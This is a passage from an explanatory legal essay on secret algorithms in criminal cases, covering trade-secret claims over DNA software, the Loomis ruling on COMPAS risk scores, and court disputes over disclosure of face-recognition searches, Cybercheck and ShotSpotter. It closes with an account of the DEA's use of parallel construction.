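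Wexler also argues that protective orders are enough. Courts use them for other sensitive information, such as witnesses' medical records, and can also seal documents or close the courtroom. Criminal defendants already have much narrower rights to discovery than people in civil lawsuits, so a trade secret privilege does them more harm. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2018), she adds that Cybergenetics began offering defence experts limited access under protective orders after she posted a draft of her article in February 2017. The offer suggests that the company could tolerate some inspection, but its terms in *Pickett*, which included an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach, show that such offers can be hard to accept.

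Finally, Wexler argues that the privilege gives owners more than trade-secret law does. That law lets them sue someone who obtains or uses a secret improperly, but the privilege also lets them withhold it from someone who has stolen nothing and has promised confidentiality. The privilege, she says, also encourages owners to claim too much. She reports that in a federal case in Texas, the government itself cited trade secrets to withhold details of an investigative program. The defence needed those details to find out whether using the program without a warrant had violated the Fourth Amendment.

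Patent cases support her comparison. In *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, Michaels (2023) concludes that courts have generally limited trade-secret privilege claims in patent lawsuits. A leak could do more commercial damage in those lawsuits than in a criminal case because the parties are often competitors, and the party asking for the code isn't facing prison.

### The case for keeping the code secret

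Perlin argues against disclosure in *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, which cites rulings up to December 2021. He says that Cybergenetics spent millions of dollars over two decades developing TrueAllele, its main product. Patents cover the technology but do not reveal the code, and enforcing a patent can cost tens of millions of dollars. At least ten other groups have developed similar software, and he says competitors are keen to learn how TrueAllele works.

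If a program's trade secrets leak, the company that makes it could lose its main advantage. A reviewer who has learned how the program solves a difficult problem cannot unlearn it, and could use the idea in another product without copying any code. Perlin cites five civil cases in which he says protective orders failed, and argues that courts typically only make the offender repay legal fees. A small company with one main product could lose far more than those fees.

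Perlin also thinks a defendant would gain little in return for this risk. None of the eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele used its source code, and scientists can measure how well a program performs without reading its code. If the risk drove companies out of the market, innocent people could suffer too. He lists 14 cases in which innocence projects or people seeking relief after conviction used TrueAllele.

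These are reasonable concerns, but they do not all support a privilege. A judge can refuse a request for irrelevant code whether or not it is secret, and commercial value does not make relevant code less useful to the defence. The faults found in FST and breath-test machines show that access sometimes matters, so courts need to examine each request.

### How often do secrets leak?

One of Perlin's examples supports both sides. In *Bradford Technologies, Inc. v. NCV et al*, a civil lawsuit over trade secrets and copyright, someone violated an order protecting the defendants' source code. In November 2012 the judge halted most of the case to investigate whether the plaintiff had improperly used that code, and considered serious sanctions. Protective orders can clearly fail, but the plaintiff accused of misusing the code was the other party to a commercial dispute, a situation Wexler distinguishes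 from a criminal trial.

The record in criminal cases is more reassuring. In *Your Secrets Are Safe With Us* (2015), Levine and Flowers, two federal prosecutors writing in a personal capacity, looked at the almost twenty years after Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996. They found no sign that any of the hundreds of federal investigations and prosecutions for trade secret theft in that period had led to a trade secret becoming public. Prosecutors often obtain separate protective orders before the indictment, before trial and for the trial itself.

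This evidence has limits. The two prosecutors wanted to persuade companies to report thefts, and they looked for public disclosure, so they would have missed a competitor quietly using what it had learned. The 1996 Act also requires judges to protect trade secrets in those prosecutions and lets the government immediately appeal an order to disclose one. A software company in an ordinary murder case usually must rely on the judge's discretion under Rule 16 or a similar state rule. Still, courts can reduce the risk of a leak, and the record gives little reason to assume that one will happen whenever an expert sees the code.

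### Does secrecy encourage better forensic software?

One argument in *Foley* was that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free. Siems and colleagues studied the market for DNA-mixture software to test this kind of claim, and concluded that showing code to defendants was unlikely to discourage innovation.

They argue that copying code saves a competitor only part of the cost of entering the market. Courts expect developers to publish their general methods, so mostly the code and its settings remain secret, and copyright prevents competitors from copying the code directly. A new program also needs its own validation studies, which take time and often depend on samples and equipment from crime laboratories. Several open-source programs already exist, yet only one state, Colorado, had made considerable use of one, and it later adopted STRmix. If access to code were the main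 obstacle, the open-source programs should have been more widely adopted.

Past court rulings also protect established companies. When Cuyahoga County in Ohio bought TrueAllele, its board's agenda described the program's record of admissibility hearings in six states as "a great advantage", because the laboratory would not need another hearing. States that started with TrueAllele tended to keep it. These advantages would remain even if a defence expert inspected the code, though they might shrink if inspections led judges to rely less on earlier rulings.

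The argument is less convincing for copied ideas. Siems and colleagues suggest that companies could detect copying by checking the code their competitors had to disclose. They could if courts made the code public, but a protective order would normally keep it from competitors. Copyright also does not protect what a program does, so a former reviewer might reuse an approach without infringing copyright, although this could still violate the protective order. Finally, the research describes a market in which companies usually kept their code secret, and nobody has observed what would happen if courts routinely ordered disclosure.

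Natalie Ram, another legal scholar, argues that well-designed criminal justice tools can be produced without secrecy, and proposes funding their development through prizes and government grants instead. STRmix came from government-funded laboratories, which supports her view that public money can produce a successful program. But its developers keep the code confidential and sell the program, so it is not an example of development without secrecy.

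Secrecy may also encourage companies to improve the wrong things about their software. Crime laboratories buy the software on behalf of the public, but police and prosecutors get more direct credit for solving a case than for avoiding a wrongful arrest. A company can therefore attract customers with a program that gives more results, even if it doesn't make fewer mistakes. Outside review gives the company a stronger reason to look for its own errors.

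### The terms of access

STRmix's developers have resisted court orders to produce the code but voluntarily let defence experts who sign a confidentiality agreement inspect it. Siems and colleagues describe this access as sharply limited. An inspection can end before the expert gets the program to run, as the three-day review in *Caneiro* did.

The conditions determine which experts are willing to take part. A person paid for a few days' work has little reason to risk a million-dollar penalty, especially for an accidental breach. An academic may not accept a ban on publication, and a software engineer may not want to sign a contract that could limit future work. This leaves the defence with fewer experts to choose from, and they may not be the best qualified.

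Restrictions also make a review slower. DisputeSoft's guide, *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner*, argues that companies sometimes demand restrictions mainly to increase the other side's costs. DisputeSoft examines code for lawyers, so it has an interest in easier access. But whatever a company's motive, if an expert charges by the hour, a ban on search tools or ordinary notes means that a public defender's fixed budget pays for less of the review.

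A confidentiality agreement, like the protective order in *Ellis*, can also keep an expert's findings from other defendants. If an expert discovers that a program gives the wrong ratio when two contributors share a rare allele, the expert may be unable to tell other defendants, who could otherwise test for the problem.

A court order is better than a private agreement in this respect because a judge can change it, as Judge Caproni did when she released FST's code. A private agreement may have no judge supervising it. Courts could avoid much of the problem by letting experts describe what a fault does and which samples trigger it, without quoting the code. The company would keep most of its commercial advantage, and other laboratories could check their cases for the fault.

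### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS differed from these disputes because the program played no part in proving his guilt. Wisconsin prosecutors said he was the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could consider them at sentencing.

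The judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) explains that the program rated three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. Prosecutors nevertheless told the judge to use them in choosing the sentence.

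The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement followed by five years of supervision in the community. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

#### What Loomis could check

Loomis could check the answers to 21 questions about his past. For example, the answers showed that police had arrested him 12 times and that he had returned to custody at least five times while on parole. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, did not disclose how much each answer counted, so if the correct number of arrests had been ten, Loomis could not have known whether fixing the error would have changed his score from high to medium.

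A defence expert testified that the sentencing judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even which state those people came from. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his rights to an individual sentence and to one based on accurate information. He also objected that COMPAS took gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence unanimously. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley distinguished earlier cases in which judges had used reports that defendants could not see, because Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report. This was a weak answer to his complaint, since neither of them could check the report's result if they didn't know how the program worked.

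The court also cited studies of COMPAS with mixed results. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the program predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same system found that the general risk scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. ProPublica's analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that the program was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as high risk, a finding Northpointe disputed. The court said it was not in a position to judge the scientific reliability of this research.

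Even good general studies would not have answered Loomis's question. Cen and colleagues point out that a defendant who sees only his own answers and scores cannot tell whether the result reflects his circumstances, patterns in a wider group, or a mismatch between the people whose data was used to develop the program and the people it now assesses.

#### The limits and the warnings

The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also may not be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The court accepted the sentence because the judge had given other reasons for it.

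This distinction is hard to apply. A judge has little reason to consult a score that does not affect the sentence, and a score that tips a close decision towards prison has affected the sentence even if it was only one of several factors. Given Loomis's long record, his score plausibly changed nothing, but a defendant with a shorter record might have more reason to worry.

The court required written warnings to judges about the program's secrecy, its reliance on group data and the lack of a completed study on Wisconsin's population. Judges must also be told that the program compares defendants with a national sample, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.

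The legal blog Written Description (2017) reported that the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, after asking the federal government for its views. This left the Wisconsin ruling in place, but the Court did not decide whether it was right.

### Do the warnings work?

The best direct evidence on the Wisconsin warnings is an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They showed 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in them, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the people who reoffended.

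Some participants received a plainer warning that the program's predictions were not very accurate, but the results were essentially the same. The problem therefore does not seem to be simply that people failed to understand the legal wording. Readers who are warned that a score might be wrong still do not know whether it is too high or too low, so they have no obvious way to correct it.

The participants in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment were not judges, and they decided on bail, not prison sentences. Judges have more experience and may learn to ignore scores they distrust, or may stop noticing a warning that appears in every report. The experiment therefore does not prove that the warnings fail in Wisconsin courtrooms, but it gives little reason to treat them as a substitute for letting someone test the program.

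### How a risk score differs from evidence of guilt

Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test for scientific evidence. The court did not consider the argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A defendant at that stage instead relies mainly on the constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information.

A DNA result also differs from a risk score in that it concerns a past event, whether a person contributed to the sample, while a risk score describes how often people with similar records reoffend. If seven in ten people in a group reoffend, the score can be accurate for the group even though the other three never do. A defendant's later conduct therefore cannot disprove the score, and the judge has to choose the sentence before that conduct takes place.

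To challenge a risk score, the defence needs to know which group the program used for comparison, how much each answer counted, and how often people with the same score reoffended in the defendant's state. An expert could examine much of this under a protective order without reading every line of the program. However, such an order could not have given Loomis a study of reoffending rates in Wisconsin, because nobody had completed one.

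## Must the state explain a tool it used only to find a suspect?

Police often use software to find a suspect and then build the case from other evidence, such as witnesses or a search of the suspect's home. If prosecutors never offer the software's output at trial, a judge has little reason to hold a *Daubert* or *Frye* hearing on it. A defendant who wants to challenge the software must instead request information about it in discovery or attack a warrant that relied on it. Many recent rulings on these challenges concern face recognition.

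### How a face search works

To start a search, the operator chooses a probe image, usually a still from surveillance footage or a picture from social media, and may edit it, for example to correct the lighting. The software turns the face into a template, a coded description of its features, and compares it with the templates of known people in a database of arrest photos, driving-licence photos or pictures from the internet. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring photos in order. A person then decides whether to pass any of them to investigators.

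A similarity score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. In a brief summarised in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), the biometrics expert Michael King explained that a score's meaning depends on the algorithm, and that police may set a low threshold so that the search always returns a full list. If the person in the probe image is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

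Larger databases contain more look-alikes. Suppose that photos of two different people score above a similarity threshold once in every ten million comparisons. A search of one million arrest photos would then produce a false candidate about one time in ten. Clearview AI, which collects pictures from the internet, advertises a database of more than 70 billion images. At the same rate, a search of that size would produce about 7,000 false candidates. A company can raise the threshold or show only the top few results, but the closest stranger among billions of photos may look very much like the person police want.

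People also make mistakes when they choose from the list. In a brief for an Ohio case, the American Civil Liberties Union (2026) cites research in which people chose wrongly about half the time. It also cites tests from 2019 in which some algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Newer algorithms may do better, but defendants can't check how well the one in their case performed unless they know which one it was.

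### How a lead can shape later evidence

After a search, detectives often show a witness a photo array, which mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of similar-looking people called fillers. In *State v. Arteaga*, another New Jersey ruling, Mawla (2023) pointed out that if the software has found the wrong person, the witness has no picture of the real offender to choose.

The array is also a weak check on the software because the witness and the software may make the same mistake. The software picked the suspect for resembling the person in the footage, perhaps from millions of faces, while a filler only has to fit a general description. An innocent suspect may therefore look more like the offender than anyone else in the array, and the witness may pick that person because of the resemblance alone.

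Evidence from someone who knows the suspect is different. A sister who recognises her brother in a video relies on years of familiarity with his face, even if police found her only because the software gave them his name.

### The argument that a lead is not evidence

Ohio police chief Robert Swanson told News 5 Cleveland of facial recognition, "It's not evidence, it's not evidentiary. It's just to give us direction" (*Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*). Prosecutors make the same argument in court, saying that the jury will judge the witnesses and physical evidence, so a defendant has no need to examine a program that only told police where to look. In *Miles*, New Jersey's police chiefs' association argued that the technology had "played only a minimal role" (NJSACOP, 2025).

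A duty to explain every lead would also create a lot of work. Swanson's department, in a suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches in 2025, and one search returned 284 leads. Most leads probably contribute nothing to a prosecution, so prosecutors could avoid most of this work by disclosing a search only when it led to the person charged.

The argument is weaker when a defendant wants to show that police settled on the wrong person too early. The list may include someone else, ranked above or below the defendant, whom police should have investigated, and a jury can't consider that possibility if it never learns the list existed.

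Some courts have nevertheless sided with the prosecution. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), police in Florida did not tell Willie Lynch that the face recognition software had given him only one star for confidence. The appeals court found no *Brady* violation because Lynch had not shown a reasonable probability that the information would have changed the verdict, according to *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). A Michigan court rejected as too speculative a request to find out whether police had used face recognition at all.

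That second ruling is a particular problem because police often leave the software out of their reports. The American Civil Liberties Union's brief cites a Washington Post investigation of records from police in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations. The Post found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

### State v. Arteaga

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, taking $8,950 and hitting an employee with a pistol. New Jersey analysts searched for his face and found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York City police, whose analyst took a new still from it and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the store manager each picked him from a photo array.

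His lawyers asked for thirteen items of information about the search. Prosecutors supplied two, the matching photo and the list of candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused the other eleven, reasoning that New York's police were outside the prosecutor's control and that their search had produced only a picture for the array.

The Appellate Division reversed in June 2023 and ordered disclosure of all eleven items, including the source code. It treated New York's police as part of the prosecution team because they had run the search at New Jersey's request. It also applied the particularized-need test it had developed for DNA software in *Pickett*. Arteaga met the test with a specific list and a detailed declaration from an expert, who said that nobody could replicate the result without the information.

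Judge Mawla did not agree that the witnesses' identifications should be excluded if the state failed to produce the information. The court considered the photo arrays flawed but admissible. Arteaga could use whatever he learned about the software to question the witnesses and challenge the investigation, but the ruling set no penalty for the state if he learned nothing.

Arteaga had won one of the broadest disclosure orders in the country, but it gave him little to use in his defence. Prosecutors later said they could not supply details of a search made in another state, although they had not argued this on appeal. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail, and he accepted a plea deal instead of waiting for a trial, which gave the prosecution a conviction without explaining the search.

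### State v. Miles

Three years after *Arteaga*, New Jersey's Supreme Court considered whether every defendant could get the same thirteen items. Someone had shot and killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in June 2021. A confidential informant, who had not seen the shooting, watched footage recorded two blocks away and recognised a man as "Fat Daddy". The informant gave police the man's Instagram username and his ex-girlfriend's name and address.

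An officer ran the man's Instagram profile picture through a regional face-recognition system and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. The informant later identified Miles's police photo as Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend recognised him in stills from a shop's camera, recorded about ninety minutes before the shooting. Nobody identified him as the gunman, and a bystander had told police in a note that the gunman's surname was Collins.

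The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce all thirteen items. They handed over four pages, which appeared to come from two searches with ten results each. Miles ranked eighth in one. In the other, five different photos of him were the top five results, and other people ranked below him.

Five photos of the same man at the top of the second list are better evidence of a resemblance than one photo would be, which favours the prosecution. But in the first list, the software rated seven results as closer matches than Miles, which helps the defence. Nobody can tell which list deserves more weight without knowing whether the searches used different databases, algorithms or versions of the picture.

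#### What the court ordered

Justice Fasciale, who had written *Pickett* while on the Appellate Division, delivered the unanimous ruling on 24 June 2026. The court declined to treat *Arteaga* as a fixed checklist, but it required prosecutors to identify the tools and materials police used and explain how police used them.

The table compares the thirteen requests with the ruling.

| What the defence requested | What *Miles* required |
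|---|---|
| 1. Software name, maker, version and year | Disclose |
| 2. Source code | Not on the existing record |
| 3. Facial measurements and their weights | Not on the existing record, if proprietary |
| 4. Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
| 5. Results in government tests | Disclose |
| 6. Original probe image | Disclose |
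| 7. Edited copies and a list of edits | Disclose |
| 8. Matching photo and its score or rank | Partly supplied already |
| 9. Explanation of the scores or ranks | Disclose |
| 10. Full list of candidates | Partly supplied already |
| 11. Details of the database | Disclose information about the database |
| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Disclose |
| 13. Analyst's name and training | Disclose |

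Miles therefore kept most of what the trial judge had given him. The court said that a defendant will usually need at least this kind of basic information for a fair trial, even if prosecutors do not plan to mention the search to the jury.

Prosecutors had argued that the informant's information alone would have led police to Miles. This is plausible, since police had his ex-girlfriend's name and address and could have asked her who he was. But the police chose to use the software, and the court thought Miles was entitled to examine that choice. Information about the software could help him challenge the witnesses who recognised him, question the officers about how well they understood the software, and suggest that someone else was guilty.

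New Jersey's attorney general had already conceded much of this, accepting in a brief that it would be prudent to disclose the image police submitted, the matches they received and the general context of the search. The office objected mainly to requests for details of how the software worked internally.

#### Why the court did not order the source code

The trial judge had read *Arteaga* as making proprietary information available in every face-recognition case. He had not considered either step of the *Pickett* test.

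The Supreme Court thought it was too early for it to apply the test. Arteaga had supported his request with an expert's declaration, but the record in *Miles* contained little about the reliability of the particular software. Miles's lawyer also told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me."

The ruling leaves Miles free to ask for the code again. It makes sense to disclose the program's name, the edited images and the test results first, because they may reveal a problem that justifies a request for code. They may also be more useful than the code, because they show how the software performs and what the police did with it. But as Lesley notes, the ruling still lets a company use a trade-secret claim to withhold proprietary details from a defendant who cannot yet show a need for them.

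The state may also be unable to produce the required information. The New Jersey State Police told prosecutors that it had no record of a request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the search results had come from. Fasciale left it to the trial judge to choose a remedy if the state fails to produce the information, and until a judge does so, *Miles* has the same weakness as *Arteaga*.

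### Johnson v. State

A Maryland court addressed that weakness in August 2025. The case began in February 2023, when a man robbed a mobile-phone shop in Rockville and punched an employee. Police ran a still from the shop's camera through face-recognition software, which led them to Craig Johnson. They watched his home, searched it and arrested him. They found shoes that a detective thought matched the robber's, but they did not find the robber's distinctive jacket.

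Prosecutors did not tell the defence about the software until eight days before the trial, almost a year after the defence asked for discovery. They produced a three-page email with the surveillance image, two photos of Johnson and some information about him. They said that Johnson was the only result and that they did not know which program police had used.

The trial judge found that prosecutors had broken the discovery rules and offered to postpone the trial, but Johnson refused. He had been in jail for a year. A jury had recently acquitted him of unrelated burglary charges, according to the Public Justice Center's *Failing to disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025). At the one-day trial, the employee said she was 100% certain he was the robber, though she had not identified him beforehand. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to fifteen years,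 with all but five suspended.

In *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland* (Nazarian, 2025), the Appellate Court of Maryland reversed the conviction. Only the search had connected Johnson to the case, and everything else followed from it, so it did not matter that prosecutors never mentioned it to the jury. Prosecutors said they had nothing more to disclose, so a postponement would only have led to "the same trial" later.

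The court held that the trial judge should have granted the motion to dismiss. It worried that any other outcome would reward police for losing or failing to keep information they had to disclose. Maryland prosecutors now have a stronger reason to find out which program the police used, because the state lost this conviction by not knowing. But Johnson had spent a year in jail before his trial, and the reversal came more than two years after his arrest.

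The opinion is unreported, so other courts do not have to follow it. But since October 2024, a Maryland statute, *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024), has required prosecutors to disclose whether police used face recognition, the name of each system and the databases they searched. EDRM's *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (2026) adds that prosecutors must disclose this even if the defence does not ask, and that judges may exclude evidence as a penalty.

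The statute covers only results that "led to further investigative action", so prosecutors in a case like *Miles* may not have to name the candidates whom police ignored. A defendant would want those names to argue that police overlooked another suspect.

### State v. Tolbert

In Ohio, the dispute has been about what police must tell a judge before a search. Someone shot Blake Story from behind on a Cleveland street on 14 February 2024, and cameras recorded the shooting. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man leave the area around an apartment building and walk to a shop. They thought his build, hairstyle, clothing and walk matched the gunman's.

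Detectives sent images from the shop to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview. The centre reported a "likely match" for Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole at an apartment in the building. A detective then applied for a warrant. His affidavit said police had "received an identification" from the "Fusion center". It did not mention face recognition, the other candidates, or the report's warning that results were only leads. Police searched the apartment and found a gun and a black Adidas tracksuit.

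The software had compared Tolbert with the man in the shop, not directly with the gunman, so even a perfect match would have shown only who went to the shop. Detectives made the link to the shooting by comparing the two men in the videos.

The trial judge suppressed the evidence in January 2025, comparing the intelligence centre to an anonymous informant. An appeals court reversed that September because the judge had skipped several steps. Calabrese (2025) explained in *State v. Tolbert* that the trial judge had to decide whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly made a false statement and, if so, whether the rest of the affidavit still justified the search. The judge also had to consider whether the detective had presented an important inference as a fact. The appeals court did not answer those questions itself.

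The trial court then ruled for Tolbert again, and the state appealed a second time. The American Civil Liberties Union reports in its April 2026 brief that the court treated the warrant application as a court filing in the new ruling. Clearview states in its disclaimer that its results may not be used in court filings.

The disclaimer is a weak basis for suppression because a judge can rely on tips and hearsay when issuing a warrant, and a company's warning does not change that rule. The affidavit's wording is a better basis. "Identification" suggests much more certainty than "likely match", and the issuing judge could not ask about software that the affidavit didn't mention.

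The state can still argue that the other facts in the affidavit were enough to justify the search. An appeals court could accept that argument even if it finds the affidavit misleading. The affidavit said that detectives had seen the man from the shop go in and out of the apartment's front entrance, but the defence says cameras recorded the gunman using a different building on the night of the shooting. The omission has kept the gun out of a murder case for much of the time since January 2025. One more sentence in the affidavit might have avoided the dispute or led the judge to ask for more evidence.

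The people most clearly harmed by a false match may never get a suppression hearing, because prosecutors drop the charges, but they can sue. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his claim against the detective proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge wrote that police may not arrest someone on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The claim has not yet gone to trial, but the ruling gives police a financial reason to check a match before making an arrest.

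### Cybercheck

In the face-recognition cases, prosecutors wanted to keep the software out of the trial. Prosecutors who used Cybercheck often wanted to show the jury its results, but its maker would not explain how the software produced them.

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold police Cybercheck, software meant to place a suspect at a crime scene without phone company records. Its founder, Adam Mosher, said it used machine learning to search public internet data, assembled a "cyber profile" of a person, and worked out when that person's devices had been near particular wireless networks. Cybercheck's reports included high accuracy figures but not the data needed to check them. NBC News reported in 2024 that police had used the software in thousands of cases.

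A defence lawyer who has the photos from a face search can at least compare the two faces. With Cybercheck, the lawyer had a name, a place and a time, but no independent way to confirm that the device had been there. Phone records or the wireless network's logs might have confirmed it, but police found a report most attractive when they had no such records.

Defence lawyers in Ohio asked for Cybercheck's code, and judges ordered the company to produce it. In 2023 an Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck report because Mosher refused to reveal how the software worked. A New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence the same year, finding that prosecutors had not shown it was reliable or generally accepted. These rulings did not necessarily end the cases, since prosecutors could continue with any other evidence they had.

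Defence lawyers also accused Mosher of giving false testimony about his experience as an expert witness, saying that he had not testified in Canadian cases he had cited. The accusation led to investigations, but it does not prove that he lied or that any particular report was wrong. Still, when a company withholds its code and data, a court has little besides the founder's word to rely on, so doubts about his testimony matter more than they would if others could test the program.

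At least one Ohio jury heard Cybercheck evidence and convicted a defendant of murder before these problems became widely known. A court's decision to exclude such evidence in a later case does not reopen an earlier one, and a convicted defendant has to persuade a court that the evidence affected the verdict.

### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter uses microphones placed around a city to detect gunfire. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang one second before another, the source is about 340 metres closer to the first. With several microphones, the software can estimate the location from the differences in arrival time. It also classifies the sound, and a human reviewer can overrule that classification. Police use the alerts to decide where to send officers, and prosecutors have used later reports as evidence of where and when someone fired a gun.

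In May 2020, Safarian Herring was shot while riding in Michael Williams's car in Chicago, and later died. Williams said someone in another car had fired. Police arrested Williams that August, relying heavily on a silent video and a ShotSpotter alert. His lawyers said the ShotSpotter software had first classified the sound as a firework, that a reviewer had changed this to gunfire, and that a later report gave a different address. The company denied altering evidence to suit the police.

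The defence asked for a hearing on whether the method was scientifically sound. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence instead, and in July 2021 they asked the judge to dismiss the case for lack of evidence. Williams had spent almost a year in jail. Because the hearing never took place, no court decided whether the reviewer was right to change the classification.

An Illinois judge also held ShotSpotter in contempt for refusing to hand over internal material that defence lawyers had requested. Contempt pressures the company directly, whereas excluding a report penalises the prosecution. It can also allow a company that is not a party to the case to appeal the order. But it does not by itself give the defendant the material, and an appeal can add months to the wait.

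Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson decided to end the contract. The company, which had renamed itself SoundThinking the year before, kept selling the system to other cities.

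## How does parallel construction hide a method from the court?

Police who leave a tool out of their reports still have to explain how they found the suspect. In parallel construction, they find the evidence a second time, using a method they are willing to describe in court. The hidden source may be a wiretap, an informant, a phone-tracking device or a computer program.

### From a secret tip to a traffic stop

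The best-documented version uses a traffic stop, which police call a "wall stop" or "whisper stop". Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018), a study of parallel construction, found dozens of published court opinions that mention such stops. They usually go like this:

1. A federal agency learns from a source it wants to protect that a certain vehicle is carrying drugs.
2. An agent asks state or local police to stop the vehicle, often without telling them why.
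3. An officer follows it until the driver commits a traffic offence, such as speeding or failing to signal.
4. The officer asks for permission to search the vehicle, or brings a dog to sniff it.
5. The officer finds drugs and writes a report that begins with the traffic offence.

Every step in that report can be lawful. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a car if they have probable cause to believe the driver has broken a traffic law, whatever their real motive. Police don't need a warrant for a dog sniff, and a driver who agrees to a search gives up most grounds for objecting to it.

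To suppress evidence, the defendant must point to an unlawful search or seizure, and the police report describes none. Even if the tip came from an illegal wiretap, the judge doesn't know about it and rules on the traffic stop alone. The defendant also can't use the tip itself, which might show that an informant lied or named someone else as the owner of the drugs.

### United States v. Alverez-Tejeda

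In one extreme case, *United States v. Alverez-Tejeda*, agents of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) staged the theft of a car linked to a leader of a drug ring (Kozinski, 2007). They had bought drugs from inside the car, and intercepted calls and surveillance suggested that Ascension Alverez-Tejeda was using it to carry more. The staging began when he and his girlfriend reached a traffic light.

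The DEA staged a theft of Alverez-Tejeda's car in which everyone except the couple inside was an agent or a cooperating officer. The car in front stalled, and a truck tapped his bumper from behind at one or two miles an hour. When he got out to look, two officers pulled up and arrested the truck driver for drunk driving. They had the couple drive to a nearby car park, leave the keys in the car and sit in the police cruiser. Someone then drove off in the car. The officers chased it with sirens on, came back to say the thief had escaped, and dropped the couple at a hotel. The agents then got a warrant to search the car and found cocaine and methamphetamine.

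The trial judge suppressed the drugs, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The agents already had the legal authority to seize the car openly, so their lies gave them access only to what they had a right to take. Judge Alex Kozinski reasoned that the need to stop the drugs and protect the wider investigation justified the ruse, which had injured nobody. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but did not endorse the operation "as a model for future creative seizures".

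The ruse deceived Alverez-Tejeda, but the judges knew about the intercepted calls, the drug purchases and the staged theft, and the defence could challenge how the agents had seized the car. The case therefore supports hiding an investigation from suspects while it is under way, but not giving a judge a false account later.

In *Arizona v. Wakil*, a false account of a traffic stop reached the courtroom. Police attributed the stop to an improper attachment on the windshield of Wakil's rental car, concealing a tracking device that the government had put on the car without a warrant. The device came to light only in separate federal proceedings. An Arizona judge then rejected the argument that the windshield attachment gave police an independent basis for the stop, and overturned Wakil's conviction.

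### The Special Operations Division

Reuters' *US directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* made the practice widely known in August 2013. It described a DEA unit, the Special Operations Division (SOD), that passed information from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of phone records to authorities across the country. The cases rarely involved national security. Truthdig's *DEA Covering Up Surveillance on Americans, Report Says* quotes a document instructing agents that their use of SOD "cannot be revealed or discussed in any investigative function".

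Gulf News' *US agents directed to cover up investigations*, an abridged version of the Reuters report, includes a former agent's account of receiving the tips. SOD told agents only which vehicle to look for, and when and at which truck stop to expect it. State police found an excuse to stop the vehicle, and after an arrest the agents pretended that the investigation had begun with the traffic stop. Two senior DEA officials defended the technique as legal and said agents used it almost daily. Another current or former agent estimated that the tips were accurate 60% of the time. When a tip is wrong, the driver usually isn't charged, so no court examines why police chose that car.

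Tax investigators had similar instructions in 2005 and 2006, when the Internal Revenue Manual required them to omit SOD tips from affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files, according to a timeline by the digital-rights group EFF.

After the Reuters report, the journalist CJ Ciaramella filed a public-records request, *DEA policies on "parallel construction"*, for the DEA's training materials. Human Rights Watch reviewed the documents he obtained. The documents presented parallel construction as a way to use intelligence in criminal cases without exposing how the government gathered it, and described dismissing a case as "the last resort" for protecting that information. The idea is older than SOD, which dates from 1994. A 1983 government document proposed a "firebreak" in the trail of evidence leading back to intelligence sources.

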